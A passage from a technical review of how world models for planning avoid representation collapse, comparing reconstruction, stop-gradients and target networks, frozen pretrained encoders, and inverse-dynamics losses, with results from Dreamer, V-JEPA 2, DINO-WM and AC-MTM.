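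Dreamer's success is weaker evidence for reconstruction when planning by distance. DreamerV3 trains a policy on imagined sequences with predicted rewards instead of comparing embeddings with a goal image. The policy can learn to ignore whatever doesn't affect the reward, which a fixed distance to the goal can't do.

In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) train Dreamer 4 on reconstruction and prediction in separate stages. They first train an encoder and a decoder to restore video frames with up to 90% of their patches hidden. The loss combines squared pixel error with LPIPS, which compares images using the features of a trained vision network. They then freeze the encoder and train a larger network to predict its embeddings. This second stage can't collapse the embeddings, because it doesn't change the encoder.

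Dreamer 4 learned Minecraft from 2,541 hours of recorded play and was the first agent to find diamonds without practicing in the game. It found them in 0.7% of hour-long episodes and made an iron pickaxe in 29%. An agent built on Gemma 3, a general vision-language model, made the pickaxe in 11%. Dreamer 4's internal representations were also a better basis than Gemma 3's for imitating human players. But these representations come from the whole world model, so their advantage is only partly due to reconstruction.

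A human player could complete 14 of 16 tasks inside the simulated game, including building a wall and riding a boat. But the items in the player's inventory were sometimes unclear or changed over time. They are small on the screen, and one would expect reconstruction to be less accurate for small objects.

### A small object's share of the error

Squared pixel error gives every pixel the same weight, so if all pixels vary equally, an object that covers 1% of them contributes 1% of the error. If the encoder can store one more number, minimizing this error favors a number that reduces the background error by 2% over one that records the object perfectly.

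The comparison is often worse than this, because the whole background can change at once. In a picture of 96 by 96 pixels, an object covering 1% of the area takes up about 92 pixels. Suppose the object can be anywhere and its brightness differs from the background's by k. Leaving it out of the reconstruction adds about 92k² to the loss. If the brightness of the whole picture varies with a standard deviation of 0.1k, ignoring that variation adds 9,216 × 0.01k², which is also about 92k². A variation in brightness a tenth as large as the object's contrast therefore affects the loss as much as the object's position does, and the encoder can record it with one number instead of two.

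*R2-Dreamer* (Morihira, Nahar and colleagues, 2026) tests this objection by shrinking the important objects in five control tasks. In one task, a robot arm has to reach a target a third of its usual size, and in another, the agent has to use a cup to catch a ball a twelfth of its usual size. R2-Dreamer replaces DreamerV3's decoder with the Barlow Twins loss, applied between the image embedding and a linear projection of the model's state. This loss standardises each coordinate, so a coordinate that tracks a tiny object counts as much as one that tracks the background.

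R2-Dreamer substantially outperformed DreamerV3 on the five modified tasks. On 20 standard control tasks and 50 robot manipulation tasks, they performed about equally well on average. Removing the decoder cut training time on one task from 7.0 to 4.4 hours. Because the modified tasks were designed to expose this weakness, the results support the mechanism but provide little evidence of how often the weakness occurs. Morihira and colleagues leave moving, irrelevant backgrounds, where the objection should be strongest, for future work.

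### When the irrelevant features are stronger

A linear network reconstructs images best by keeping the directions in which the pixels vary most. In *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, Balestriero and LeCun (2024) tested whether these directions are useful for recognising objects. They filtered the photographs in Tiny ImageNet before training a classifier on them. The classifier reached 45% accuracy when the photographs kept only the directions that account for the top 90% of the pixel variance, and 55% when they kept only the directions of lowest variance, which account for just 20%.

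They also found that autoencoders learn the high-variance directions first, and so learn the useful details late in training. Networks with the same reconstruction error ranged from 50% to almost 90% accuracy on a ten-class task. A low reconstruction error is therefore no better than a low prediction error as a sign that an embedding is useful.

The conflict between reconstruction and recognition was small for images without a background. NORB's toys stand in front of a plain background, and turning one changes many pixels at once, so viewpoint probably accounts for much of the pixel variance. These conditions suit reconstruction and may help explain why LARP's decoder version was the best of the three on the unseen car.

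*Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction* (Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) derives a boundary between reconstruction and joint embedding for linear networks. The data have relevant and irrelevant features, and the networks train on randomly distorted copies of each example. Reconstruction trains a network to recover the original from a copy, while joint embedding trains it to give two copies similar embeddings, under a constraint much like sphering. Even with unlimited data, each approach discards the irrelevant features only if the distortions vary them enough.

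Let β be the strength of this variation relative to the natural variation of the irrelevant features. Suppose that every relevant feature has variance S, that the distortions add noise of variance θ to it, and that every irrelevant feature has variance λ. If the distortions don't affect the irrelevant features in any other way, the conditions simplify to

reconstruction: β² > λ(S + θ)/S² − 1

joint embedding: β² > θ/S

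The two thresholds are equal when λ = S. Reconstruction therefore needs less variation from the distortions than joint embedding does when the irrelevant features are weaker than the relevant ones, and more when they are stronger. With S = 1 and θ = 0.25, joint embedding needs β above 0.5 for any λ. Reconstruction needs no variation when λ = 0.5, but needs β above 3.4 when λ = 10.

Van Assel and colleagues found the same pattern in deep networks trained on corrupted photographs. They compared MAE, which reconstructs hidden patches, with DINO and BYOL, which match the embeddings of distorted copies. From the mildest to the most severe corruption, accuracy fell by an average of 25.1% for MAE, 10.5% for DINO and 12.4% for BYOL. The networks also differ in other ways, including BYOL's use of a different architecture, so the training objective may not explain the whole gap.

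In a world model, the passage of time partly replaces the distortions. Flickering light changes from frame to frame, so recording it doesn't help predict the next image or the next embedding. DreamerV3's decoder doesn't provide this benefit, because it reconstructs an image that the encoder has already seen. Time also doesn't help either approach discard an unchanging background.

### World models without a decoder

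Until recently, removing the decoder from Dreamer had a high price on Crafter. Hauri and Zenke's own version, Dreamer-CDP, predicts a continuous embedding of the next image and treats the target as fixed. They compare it with two earlier versions, MuDreamer and DreamerPro:

| Model | What replaces or provides the image signal | Crafter score | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | reconstruction of the image | 14.5% | 11.7 |
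| Dreamer-CDP | prediction of the next embedding | 16.2% | 9.8 |
| MuDreamer | prediction of actions and future rewards | 7.3% | 5.6 |
| DreamerPro | agreement between distorted views | 4.7% | not reported |

The Crafter score gives extra credit for rare achievements. The difference between the top two scores is within the variation between runs (p = 0.10), and DreamerV3 collected more reward. So Dreamer-CDP matches reconstruction on this benchmark but does not beat it. Dreamer-CDP also relies on the task's reward signal, and its score fell to 12.7% when Hauri and Zenke stopped the reward predictor from training the rest of the model.

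Bredis and colleagues report a clearer win with NE-Dreamer, which predicts the next embedding from the history of states and actions, using a transformer and the Barlow Twins loss. NE-Dreamer matched DreamerV3 on standard control tasks and did much better on four tasks that require an agent to remember its way through 3D rooms.

The decoder doesn't seem to explain DreamerV3's poor results in these rooms, because R2-Dreamer has no decoder and also did poorly. When Bredis and colleagues trained NE-Dreamer to match the current embedding instead of the next one, nearly all of its gain disappeared. The gain therefore came mostly from predicting the next step, which LARP's decoder also requires. A Dreamer that decodes the next image from its prediction would have been a fairer test of reconstruction, but their comparison doesn't include one.

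### Relevance before the task is known

*Unsupervised Feature Learning from Temporal Data* (Goroshin, Bruna and colleagues, 2015) argues that nobody can tell which parts of an image are irrelevant before the task is known, so the encoder should preserve as much information as possible. The pixel-share objection depends on being able to identify those parts. The paper replaces the part of Hadsell and colleagues' loss that pushes dissimilar images apart with a reconstruction loss, because pushing them apart doesn't guarantee an informative embedding.

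Lighting in the toy pictures, for example, is irrelevant if the agent only has to match a viewpoint, but Hlynsson and colleagues also ran an experiment in which one of the actions changed the lighting. An encoder that had learned to ignore lighting would have been useless for predicting that action. Hafner and colleagues make a similar point about games, where a single pixel may matter.

This is a good argument for keeping information, but a weaker one for using squared pixel error. An encoder that reduces 9,216 pixels to 64 numbers has to discard something, and reconstruction makes it discard whatever changes the fewest pixels by the smallest amounts. That is also a criterion for relevance, and it is unrelated to any task. A larger embedding has to discard less. Dreamer 4 represents each Minecraft frame with 256 tokens, whereas LeWorldModel uses a single vector of 192 numbers.

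Keeping more information can also distort the distance to the goal if the embedding includes features that the agent controls but that don't matter for the goal. For example, when a robot arm has to move a small cube, the arm covers far more of the image than the cube does. If the embedding reflects those proportions, the planner can reduce the distance more by matching the arm's pose in the goal image than by moving the cube. Features that no action can change do no harm, because they add the same amount to the distance of every plan.

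## The case for protecting the encoder from the prediction loss

Sphering, contrastive losses and reconstruction all add a requirement that a collapsed encoder cannot meet. Another approach leaves the embeddings unconstrained but prevents the encoder from changing its own prediction target. The encoder collapses by changing that target, so training may then need no anti-collapse term.

### Stop-gradient

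With a stop-gradient, the current encoder still computes the target enc(o′), but training treats the result as a constant when calculating the weight updates.

Suppose an observation is a single number x, with mean zero and variance 1, and the next observation x′ has the same variance and a correlation of c = 0.9 with x. The encoder multiplies its input by a positive weight w, and the predictor multiplies the embedding by b. The average slope of the loss with respect to w is

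ordinary gradient: 2w(b² − 2bc + 1)

stop-gradient: 2wb(b − c)

Without a stop-gradient, the slope of the loss with respect to w is positive for every b, so gradient descent always shrinks w. Even with the best predictor, b = 0.9, the slope is 0.38w. With a stop-gradient, the slope at b = 0.9 is zero and the embedding keeps its size. At b = 0.5 the slope is −0.4w, so the embedding grows, and at b = 1.2 it is 0.72w, so the embedding shrinks. A stop-gradient therefore means that the loss no longer always pushes the embedding towards collapse, but it protects the encoder only if the predictor is good or its b is too low.

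A stop-gradient also changes how training treats randomness. If the same action can have several outcomes, the expected loss is the squared distance from the prediction to the average next embedding, plus the variance of the next embedding around that average. The encoder can reduce the variance only by changing the target to leave out whatever it can't predict. With a stop-gradient, the variance term contributes no gradient, so training doesn't push the encoder to do this. Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2024) prove in *Bridging State and History Representations* that once a model's predictions equal the average next embedding, training with a stop-gradient no longer changes the model, which isn't guaranteed with ordinary gradients.

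### Target networks: BYOL and SimSiam

Both techniques became popular in image recognition. BYOL (2020) and SimSiam (2021) add a predictor that estimates the embedding of one distorted view of a photograph from the embedding of the other. SimSiam uses a stop-gradient. BYOL takes its targets from a target network, a copy of the encoder that follows it slowly. If θ stands for the encoder's weights and ξ for the copy's, each training step sets

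ξ ← αξ + (1 − α)θ

and the gradient never changes ξ directly. Ponce, Terver and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Perspectives on Non-Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*, give BYOL's α as between 0.996 and 1. At 0.996, the copy closes 0.4% of the gap at each step, so it would need about 173 steps to get halfway to an encoder that had stopped changing. With α = 0 and the same starting weights, the copy is always identical to the encoder, and the method reduces to a stop-gradient.

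At first it was unclear why BYOL and SimSiam did not collapse. Tian, Chen and Ganguli (2021) studied simple linear networks and found that both the predictor and the stop-gradient were essential to preventing it. In *Bridging the Gap from Asymmetry Tricks to Decorrelation Principles*, Liu, Suganuma and Okatani connected BYOL and SimSiam to Barlow Twins and VICReg. In their experiments, BYOL and SimSiam decorrelated their features even though no term in the loss required it.

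### Why the embeddings stay spread out

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, prove a result of this kind for an agent moving between a finite number of states. Let Φ be a matrix with one row per state, containing that state's embedding, and one column per coordinate. The predictor is a square matrix P, so the rows of ΦP are the predicted next embeddings. If T contains the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state, the rows of TΦ are the average next embeddings. Let D be a diagonal matrix of how often each state occurs, and let

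G = D(ΦP − TΦ)

be the prediction errors, weighted by these frequencies. The proof has four steps:

1. The slope of the loss with respect to P is 2ΦᵀG. For the best possible P this slope is zero, so ΦᵀG = 0. Every column of errors is orthogonal to every column of Φ, as in any least-squares fit.
2. With a stop-gradient, Φ affects the loss only through the prediction ΦP. The slope with respect to Φ is therefore 2GPᵀ, and gradient descent changes Φ at the rate Φ̇ = −2GPᵀ.
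3. Multiplying by Φᵀ gives ΦᵀΦ̇ = −2(ΦᵀG)Pᵀ = 0.
4. The rate of change of ΦᵀΦ is Φ̇ᵀΦ + ΦᵀΦ̇, which is also zero.

The diagonal entries of ΦᵀΦ are the sums of squares of each coordinate, and the other entries measure how much the coordinates overlap. If the coordinates start out large and distinct, they stay that way. Here this property comes from the encoder's starting weights, whereas a sphering layer has to impose it at every step. With ordinary gradients, the sum of squares of all embeddings would instead fall at a rate of four times the loss, until the loss reached zero.

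However, ΦᵀΦ is not quite a covariance matrix, because it doesn't subtract the mean. One of Tang and colleagues' examples has two states and a 90% chance of staying in the current state. If the embeddings have a single coordinate and start at 1 and 0, training moves them both to 0.71. The sum of their squares stays at 1, as the theorem requires, but the encoder has collapsed completely. With k independent coordinates, a constant can take up only one direction, so at least k − 1 directions must still vary. The theorem therefore guarantees variation in at least 63 directions for an embedding with 64 numbers, but guarantees none for an embedding with one.

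Tang and colleagues also identify what the encoder learns when moves between any two states are equally likely in both directions. Suppose the expected next value of a feature is λ times its current value. The larger λ² is, the more predictable the feature. If the coordinates start out orthogonal and of equal length, and all states are equally common, training never lowers the total λ² that the embedding captures, though it can stall before reaching the most predictable features. When moves are more likely in one direction than the other, the total can fall. Training a sphered encoder for prediction also favors a high total, because λ² is the fraction of a feature's variance that the predictor can explain.

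The proof depends on several assumptions:

- The encoder is a lookup table with an independent row for every state. In a neural network, a change that improves one picture's embedding also changes others.
- The predictor is linear and optimal at every moment.
- The training steps are infinitely small.
- Only the prediction loss changes the encoder, with no weight decay, the usual penalty on large weights.

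Tang and colleagues tested some of these assumptions on 100 randomly generated problems, using two initially orthogonal coordinates. The coordinates began to align when noise corrupted the predictor or when ordinary gradients replaced the stop-gradient. Larger training steps also made them align, probably because a step of size η adds η²Φ̇ᵀΦ̇ to ΦᵀΦ. This addition shrinks no direction, but it makes some grow faster than others and come to dominate, so the embedding partially collapses while getting larger.

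### Actions, memory and real networks

Ni and colleagues extend the theorem to predictors that receive the action, to agents that see only part of the state and must remember recent observations, and to target networks. Their encoder multiplies the recent observations and actions by a matrix of weights φ, and φᵀφ stays constant under similar assumptions. This protects the weights, but the embeddings can still lose spread if φ rotates towards inputs that hardly vary. In Tang and colleagues' lookup table, the weights are the embeddings, so protecting the weights also protects the embeddings.

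Ni and colleagues then trained two-dimensional linear encoders on two classic problems. In mountain car, an underpowered car has to get up a hill, and the agent sees the full state. In load-unload, the agent sees only part of the state. They compared ordinary gradients, a stop-gradient and a target network over 100 random seeds, which varied the data and the starting weights. Ni and colleagues made the two columns of φ orthogonal at the start and measured collapse by the absolute cosine of the angle between them. With a stop-gradient or a target network, the cosine stayed several orders of magnitude smaller than with ordinary gradients. They used small training steps to approximate the theory, so the experiment tests the theorem under favourable conditions.

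Their tests with nonlinear networks are closer to practice. On four simulated walking and running tasks, the embeddings started at full rank, 50. With ordinary gradients the rank collapsed, most severely on the tasks with the most inputs, and the agents earned less reward. A stop-gradient or a target network reduced the loss of rank. On 20 grid-world tasks with memory, only the target network preserved the rank. The stop-gradient lost some of it, though less than ordinary gradients did. The theorem treats the two techniques alike, so it can't explain this difference. None of these tests used images, and in all of them the reward also trained the encoder.

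The same experiments gave mixed results for predicting embeddings instead of observations. When Ni and colleagues added between 16 and 256 inputs of pure noise to the walking tasks, agents that predicted the next observation got worse much faster than agents that predicted the next embedding. On the grid worlds, which have no such noise, predicting observations worked better. This fits the case for reconstruction, which is strongest when most of the observation is relevant.

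### Training without an objective

Ponce and colleagues prove that neither technique, in general, minimises the original prediction loss or any other smooth function. BYOL's creators had already conjectured this. The example with one weight w and one predictor b shows why. With a stop-gradient, training follows the slopes

for w: 2wb(b − c)

for b: 2w²(b − c)

If the slopes for w and b came from the same function, the rate at which the slope for w changes with b would equal the rate at which the slope for b changes with w. These rates are 2w(2b − c) and 4w(b − c), which differ by 2wc. They are equal only if the encoder has collapsed (w = 0) or there is nothing to predict (c = 0).

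Without an objective, a developer can't judge progress from the loss, and the usual arguments that training must converge no longer apply. Ponce and colleagues looked for both problems by training video encoders for 300,000 steps with the code of V-JEPA, a model that uses a target network. The prediction loss was lowest early in training, but accuracy at recognising actions kept rising for some time afterwards. Accuracy later fell with a stop-gradient and levelled off with a target network. The weights never stopped changing, but this is weak evidence of a problem because they kept the learning rate fixed, so random variation between batches would have kept the weights moving even under an ordinary objective.

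The results for linear networks are more favourable. Ordinary gradients always lead to collapse, whereas a stop-gradient or a target network allows informative solutions that are generally stable. Training that comes close to one of these solutions stays there, but it is not guaranteed to come close. In 10,000 random trials with a one-dimensional input and weight decay, training reached an informative solution in 92.8% of cases with a target network and 82.0% with a stop-gradient. In the remaining cases, the encoder collapsed to zero.

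Weight decay matters here because it pulls every weight towards zero. In this one-number model, an informative solution exists only if

τ² ≥ 4ρλ

where ρ is the average square of the input, τ is the average product of the input and its target, and λ is now the strength of the weight decay. For inputs with variance 1, a feature with a correlation of 0.9 between input and target survives any λ up to about 0.2. A feature with a correlation of 0.3 survives only up to about 0.02. If several features behave like this side by side, the ones that are hard to predict disappear first, as they do when the encoder can move its target.

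### V-JEPA 2

*V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes et al., 2025) protects the encoder in both stages of training. The first stage uses more than a million hours of internet video, without action data. The encoder receives a clip with some patches missing, and a predictor estimates the embeddings of the missing patches. A target network computes the correct embeddings from the full clip, with a stop-gradient. The largest encoder has about a billion parameters.

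In the second stage, Assran and colleagues freeze the encoder and train a new predictor with 300 million parameters on less than 62 hours of robot video. The predictor learns to predict the next frame's embedding from earlier frames, the robot arm's position and its actions. The robot uses the cross-entropy method to plan towards a goal image, and replans after each action.

The researchers tested the model, V-JEPA 2-AC, on robot arms in two labs that do not appear in the training data. The table compares its success rates in one of the labs with those of Octo, which imitates demonstrations, and Cosmos, which generates video and plans with it. Each rate comes from ten trials.

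| Model | Reach a position | Grasp a cup | Grasp a box | Pick and place a cup | Pick and place a box | Planning time per action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Octo | 100% | 10% | 0% | 10% | 10% | does not plan |
| Cosmos | 80% | 0% | 20% | 0% | 0% | 4 minutes |
| V-JEPA 2-AC | 100% | 60% | 20% | 80% | 50% | 16 seconds |

V-JEPA 2-AC evaluated ten times as many action sequences per round as Cosmos and still took a fifteenth of the time. That speed is an advantage of planning with embeddings, but it also means the search with Cosmos was less thorough. The pick-and-place tasks included two intermediate goal images, so the whole task did not have to be planned from the final image alone. Assran and colleagues also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well.

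These results show that an encoder trained with a target network can support planning on real robots. They don't show that the target network is better than other protections, because both competitors differ from V-JEPA 2-AC in other ways.

### Freezing a pretrained encoder: DINO-WM

*DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024) skips the first stage and starts with DINOv2, a general-purpose image encoder that others had already trained. Because it never changes the encoder's weights, the prediction loss cannot cause collapse, as in the second stage of Dreamer 4. To avoid collapse during its own training, DINOv2 also used a slowly updated copy of the encoder.

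DINOv2 divides each image into a grid of 14 by 14 patches and represents each patch with 384 numbers. A transformer with about 19 million parameters takes the patch embeddings of up to three recent frames, with the action attached to each one. It predicts all the patch embeddings of the next frame at once. Training minimises the squared distance between this prediction and DINOv2's embedding of the real next frame. The planner again uses the cross-entropy method.

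During training the transformer processes several frames together, so Zhou and colleagues had to block its access to the frames it was supposed to predict. Without this restriction, success on PushT fell from 76% with one frame of history to 8% with three. With it, success rose to 92%. The decoder is optional and only makes the predictions visible. When Zhou and colleagues also trained the predictor on the decoder's error, success dropped from 92% to 80%.

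The table compares DINO-WM with three other world models and with three versions of DINO-WM that use different frozen encoders. ResNet is an image classifier, R3M learned from videos of people handling objects, and "DINOv2, one vector" uses DINOv2's summary of the whole image instead of its patch embeddings. For the first four tasks, the table gives success over 50 trials. For the rope and the loose particles, it gives the distance between the final and desired shapes over ten trials, where lower is better.

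| Model | Maze | Wall | Reach | PushT | Rope | Particles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRIS | 74% | 4% | 18% | 32% | 1.11 | 0.37 |
| DreamerV3 | 100% | 100% | 64% | 30% | 2.49 | 1.05 |
| TD-MPC2 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2.52 | 1.21 |
| Frozen ResNet | 98% | 12% | 6% | 20% | 1.08 | 0.90 |
| Frozen R3M | 94% | 34% | 40% | 42% | 1.13 | 0.95 |
| Frozen DINOv2, one vector | 96% | 58% | 60% | 44% | 0.84 | 0.79 |
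| DINO-WM (frozen DINOv2, patches) | 98% | 96% | 92% | 90% | 0.41 | 0.26 |

DINO-WM matched DreamerV3 on the two navigation tasks and clearly beat all three competing world models on the other four. But Zhou and colleagues trained every model without rewards, which put two of the competitors at a disadvantage. TD-MPC2 relies on rewards to shape its embedding and has no decoder that could do so instead, so its scores of zero are weak evidence of how it performs in normal use. DreamerV3 normally learns a policy from rewards too, but here it had to plan by distance to a goal.

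The rows with frozen encoders are more informative, because the prediction loss cannot change any of these encoders. Their success on PushT ranged from 20% to 90%. The single-vector version of DINOv2 did worse than DreamerV3 on Wall and about equally well on Reach. Much of DINO-WM's lead therefore comes from keeping a separate embedding for every patch, which preserves where things are, rather than from freezing the encoder.

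### What a frozen encoder costs

DINO-WM represents each frame with 196 × 384 = 75,264 numbers, compared with 192 in LeWorldModel. It took 53 seconds to produce one plan on a single graphics processor, using ten rounds of 100 action sequences each. This can still be faster than a physical simulator, which needed three seconds for a single step of the rope or particle tasks, but it is far slower than LeWorldModel and slow for a robot that has to react.

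Freezing the encoder also doesn't remove the need for data from the environment. DINO-WM's success rate on PushT was 8% with 200 recorded trajectories, 48% with 1,000 and 92% with 18,500. The predictor has to learn from scratch how actions change DINOv2's pretrained features. DINOv2 encodes each image separately, so no single embedding contains the speed of an object. This probably explains why DINO-WM did better on PushT with three frames of history than with one.

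If the encoder omits a detail that matters for the task, more experience can't add it. LARP's frozen VGG16 baseline had this problem and confused opposite views of a toy. DINO-WM's success rate was much lower on blocks of unfamiliar shapes. Assran and colleagues acknowledge the same limit for V-JEPA 2-AC, which can predict only what its video encoder represents. Neither DINOv2 nor V-JEPA 2's encoder was trained on actions, so nothing in their training prioritized the things an agent can change.

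## The case for making the embedding identify actions

A small extra network that predicts which action led from one image to the next can also prevent collapse. It receives only the embeddings of the two images, so a constant encoder would give it no information about the action. Researchers have used this task, called inverse dynamics, to learn features for control since at least 2016, and PLDM includes it among its six loss terms. Several papers from 2026 use it as the only protection against collapse. They argue that the training signal that keeps information in the embedding should come from the recorded transitions instead of a distribution chosen in advance.

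### Regressing the action

*Sensorimotor World Models* adds one term to the prediction loss, L_pred:

L = L_pred + λ‖h(enc(o), enc(o′)) − a‖²

The planner doesn't need the extra network h after training. If the encoder collapses, h receives the same input for every transition, so it can do no better than output the average action. Its error then equals the variance of the actions. Any lower error requires embeddings that carry some information about what the agent did.

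This floor doesn't fix the scale of the embeddings, because h can scale shrunken inputs back up, just as a decoder can. In practice, h takes time to adjust, and weight decay discourages the large weights it would need, but the embeddings can still end up small. In one of Boylan and Hokamp's tests, the embeddings' average standard deviation was 0.24 with an inverse-dynamics loss and 0.99 with SIGReg.

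*Sensorimotor World Models* tests what such an encoder keeps, using pictures of a dot that each action shifts horizontally and vertically. The embedding has 64 numbers, but nearly all its variance lies in two directions, and a grid of dot positions becomes a nearly square grid of embeddings. Adding a second dot that moves at random doesn't change this. Its movements give no information about the action, and encoding it would only raise the prediction error because those movements are unpredictable.

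In a related test, a triangle moved and turned. A decoder trained afterwards on the frozen embeddings drew a sharp triangle when turning was one of the actions, but a blurred blob in the right place when the triangle turned at random.

A given action also moved the dot's embedding by roughly the same vector wherever the dot was. The loss doesn't require this, but it is a simple way to make the action recoverable. It also helps a planner, because ten steps to the right move the embedding about ten times as far as one step, so the distance to the goal's embedding reflects the number of actions left.

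On the four standard planning tasks, the method roughly matched SIGReg on TwoRoom, Reacher and PushT and did better on Cube, with 84% success against SIGReg's 59% over five training seeds. Both models saw only one frame at a time. LeWorldModel normally uses three on Cube, which may be one reason SIGReg did worse here than in other groups' tests.

The loss has a single weight, λ, which needed tuning for each task: 0.1 on TwoRoom, 1 on Cube, 5 on Reacher and 30 on PushT. With the weight that was best for TwoRoom, planning on Reacher was close to random.

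### Picking the true action out of the batch

Boylan and Hokamp turn the regression into a multiple-choice question. Their method is called AC-MTM, short for Action-Contrastive Masked Transition Modeling. For each of the N transitions in a batch, h produces an estimate âᵢ of the action, and the loss compares it with all N recorded actions:

sᵢⱼ = −‖âᵢ − aⱼ‖² / (0.1d)

L_NCE = −(1/N) Σᵢ ln [exp(sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ)]

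where d is the number of values in an action. One step of the model covers five steps of the simulator, so on a task with two controls, d is 10. The total loss is the prediction loss plus 0.3 L_NCE, with the same weight on every task.

After a collapse, every transition produces the same estimate, so the model always assigns the same probabilities p₁, …, p_N to the candidates. Each candidate is the right answer exactly once, which makes the average loss −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ. This is lowest when every probability is 1/N, so a collapsed encoder's loss is at least ln N. The same bound holds for InfoNCE, but its negatives are other observations, which an encoder can often tell apart by their backgrounds. Here the negatives are actions, so recording which of nine toy cars is on the turntable doesn't help to identify a turn to the left.

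### The controlled comparison

Boylan and Hokamp trained the same encoder and predictor separately with SIGReg, plain action regression and AC-MTM, and used the same planner for all three. The table gives average success over three training seeds, with 200 trials per seed except on Scene, which has 50. In Scene, a robot arm operates a drawer, a window and buttons and moves a cube.

| Task | SIGReg | Action regression | AC-MTM |
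|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom | 85.5% | 90.2% | 90.7% |
| TwoRoom, goals four times as many steps away | 17.0% | 28.0% | 24.2% |
| Reacher | 68.8% | 31.0% | 68.3% |
| PushT | 93.2% | 85.5% | 86.7% |
| Cube | 66.2% | 79.3% | 78.8% |
| Scene | 58.0% | 75.3% | 80.0% |

Without an anti-collapse term, success on TwoRoom was 28.0%. Making the embedding identify actions can therefore prevent collapse on its own, and it gave better planning results than SIGReg on TwoRoom and Cube. On PushT, AC-MTM scored 6.5 points lower than SIGReg, a gap much larger than the variation between seeds.

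The 22-point lead on Scene is harder to interpret. Many trials start close to the goal, so a policy that acted at random succeeded in 52% of 50 trials, and SIGReg's 58% is barely better than chance. AC-MTM consistently led SIGReg, by 24, 20 and 22 points on the three seeds, but all three seeds faced the same 50 trials. On the benchmark's official tasks, which are much longer, both methods failed all 250 attempts.

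Boylan and Hokamp suggest that AC-MTM may have done better on Scene partly because its prediction error was lower, about 0.002 against 0.004. This is doubtful, because Scene is also where its embeddings had a standard deviation of 0.24 instead of 0.99. Relative to the variance of the embeddings, AC-MTM's error was about eight times larger. It is more likely that AC-MTM did better because the distances between its embeddings were more useful.

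They also tried contrasting the next embedding with other embeddings instead of contrasting actions. On PushT, this version reached only 62.5%.

### Why regression collapsed on Reacher

Action regression averaged 31.0% on Reacher over three seeds. One succeeded, scoring 68.0%, and two collapsed, scoring 11.5% and 13.5%. AC-MTM's seeds scored between 64.0% and 70.5%.

Boylan and Hokamp argue that this happens because many sequences of five actions move Reacher's arm to nearly the same place. Suppose the five actions are independent, each with variance 1, and the pictures show only their sum. The best estimate of each action is then a fifth of the sum, which explains 20% of the action's variance, so even a perfect encoder lowers the regression error only from 1 to 0.8. Collapse loses this small reduction but brings the prediction error to zero.

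The contrastive loss pushes harder against collapse, but much of the difference may come from how the losses are weighted. For Gaussian actions with ten values and a large batch, one can calculate that L_NCE falls 15 times as fast as the average regression error when an encoder starts to move away from collapse. With a weight of 0.3, it therefore opposes collapse about as strongly as regression with a weight of 4.5. *Sensorimotor World Models* used a weight of 5 on Reacher and matched SIGReg there. *Delta-JEPA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reached 80.3% on Reacher over three seeds with action regression at a weight of 10.

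So regression can work on Reacher. The better argument for AC-MTM is that it worked on all five tasks with a single weight. Boylan and Hokamp's regression baseline also used one weight for every task, but it collapsed on the task they had used to choose that weight.

### Objects the agent barely controls

In PushT, the agent's movement usually reveals the action, and the T-shaped block doesn't move until the agent touches it. The inverse-dynamics loss therefore does little to make the encoder record the block precisely. Boylan and Hokamp tested this by fitting a linear model to the frozen embeddings. It explained 79% of the variance in the block's orientation with SIGReg and 51% with AC-MTM. *Sensorimotor World Models* found a similar gap, 93% against 66%.

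The problem was worse on two puzzles in which an arm presses buttons on a grid. AC-MTM scored 34% and 26%, against 50% and 52% for SIGReg, with one training run each. A button changes almost the same way whichever action pressed it, so its state hardly helps identify the action. On the first puzzle, a linear model could recover the buttons' states almost perfectly from SIGReg's embeddings but not at all from AC-MTM's, although both encoded the arm's pose well. In four other environments, also with one run each, AC-MTM scored higher in two and tied in two.

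Zhang and colleagues reduce the problem on PushT by giving h only the difference between the two embeddings. They worry that h could otherwise predict the action from cues in a single picture. For example, if the recorded agent always heads for the door, h can predict its next move from its position alone. Such a cue can lower the error even if the embedding doesn't represent any change.

Using the difference raised success on PushT from 76.5% to 89.1%, compared with 84.5% for LeWorldModel in the same tests. Success rose by 0.7 to 4.1 points on TwoRoom, Reacher and Cube. A linear model still located the block less accurately from these embeddings than from LeWorldModel's, so the better planning did not come from encoding the block more precisely. The lead over other methods is less certain than the comparison between the two inputs, because Sub-JEPA, the version of LeWorldModel that applies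 SIGReg in subspaces, scored 63.7% on PushT in these tests but about 89% in its creators' own.

SIGReg has the opposite weakness, since it requires variance without specifying what should vary. *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* (Strohm, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) introduces a pushing task with a small pusher and several small objects. Random actions changed only 0.37% of the picture per step, compared with 0.64% in PushT. LeWorldModel with SIGReg succeeded in 3 of 1,200 trials, and its embeddings contained neither the pusher's position nor the objects' positions.

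Adding action regression while keeping SIGReg raised success to 34.8%. When Strohm and colleagues shuffled the actions, so that h had no true relationship to learn, success fell back to 0.2%. This rules out the extra network or computation as the cause of the gain. They also made the objects lighter and the pusher larger and faster, so that 1.65% of the picture changed per step. SIGReg alone then reached 53% success.

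Most of the improvement was in moving the pusher to a target, which succeeded 99% of the time. Pushing an object succeeded in 24% of medium trials and 16% of hard ones, compared with 20% and 0% for always moving in one well-chosen direction. But the repaired embedding located both the objects and the pusher to within about 15 pixels in a frame 512 pixels wide. Action regression doesn't directly require the embedding to locate the objects, so the two terms may complement each other.

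*LeWAM* (2026) also supports combining action prediction with SIGReg. Learning to predict actions as well as embeddings prevents its model from collapsing, but planning improved the model's success on PushT by 14.7 points with SIGReg and only 2.7 without it. *CF-JEPA* (2026) instead uses inverse dynamics to divide the embedding into controllable and uncontrollable parts, and reports that the resulting model is more robust than one trained with the standard loss.

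### One step or several

An embedding can identify single actions and still leave out things the agent fully controls. Suppose the encoder for the toy car on its turntable records twice the turntable's angle. A turn of 20 degrees changes this number by 40, so h can always distinguish left turns from right turns, and the next embedding is perfectly predictable, which satisfies both losses. But the front and back views of the car differ by 180 degrees, which doubles to a full circle, so they get the same embedding.

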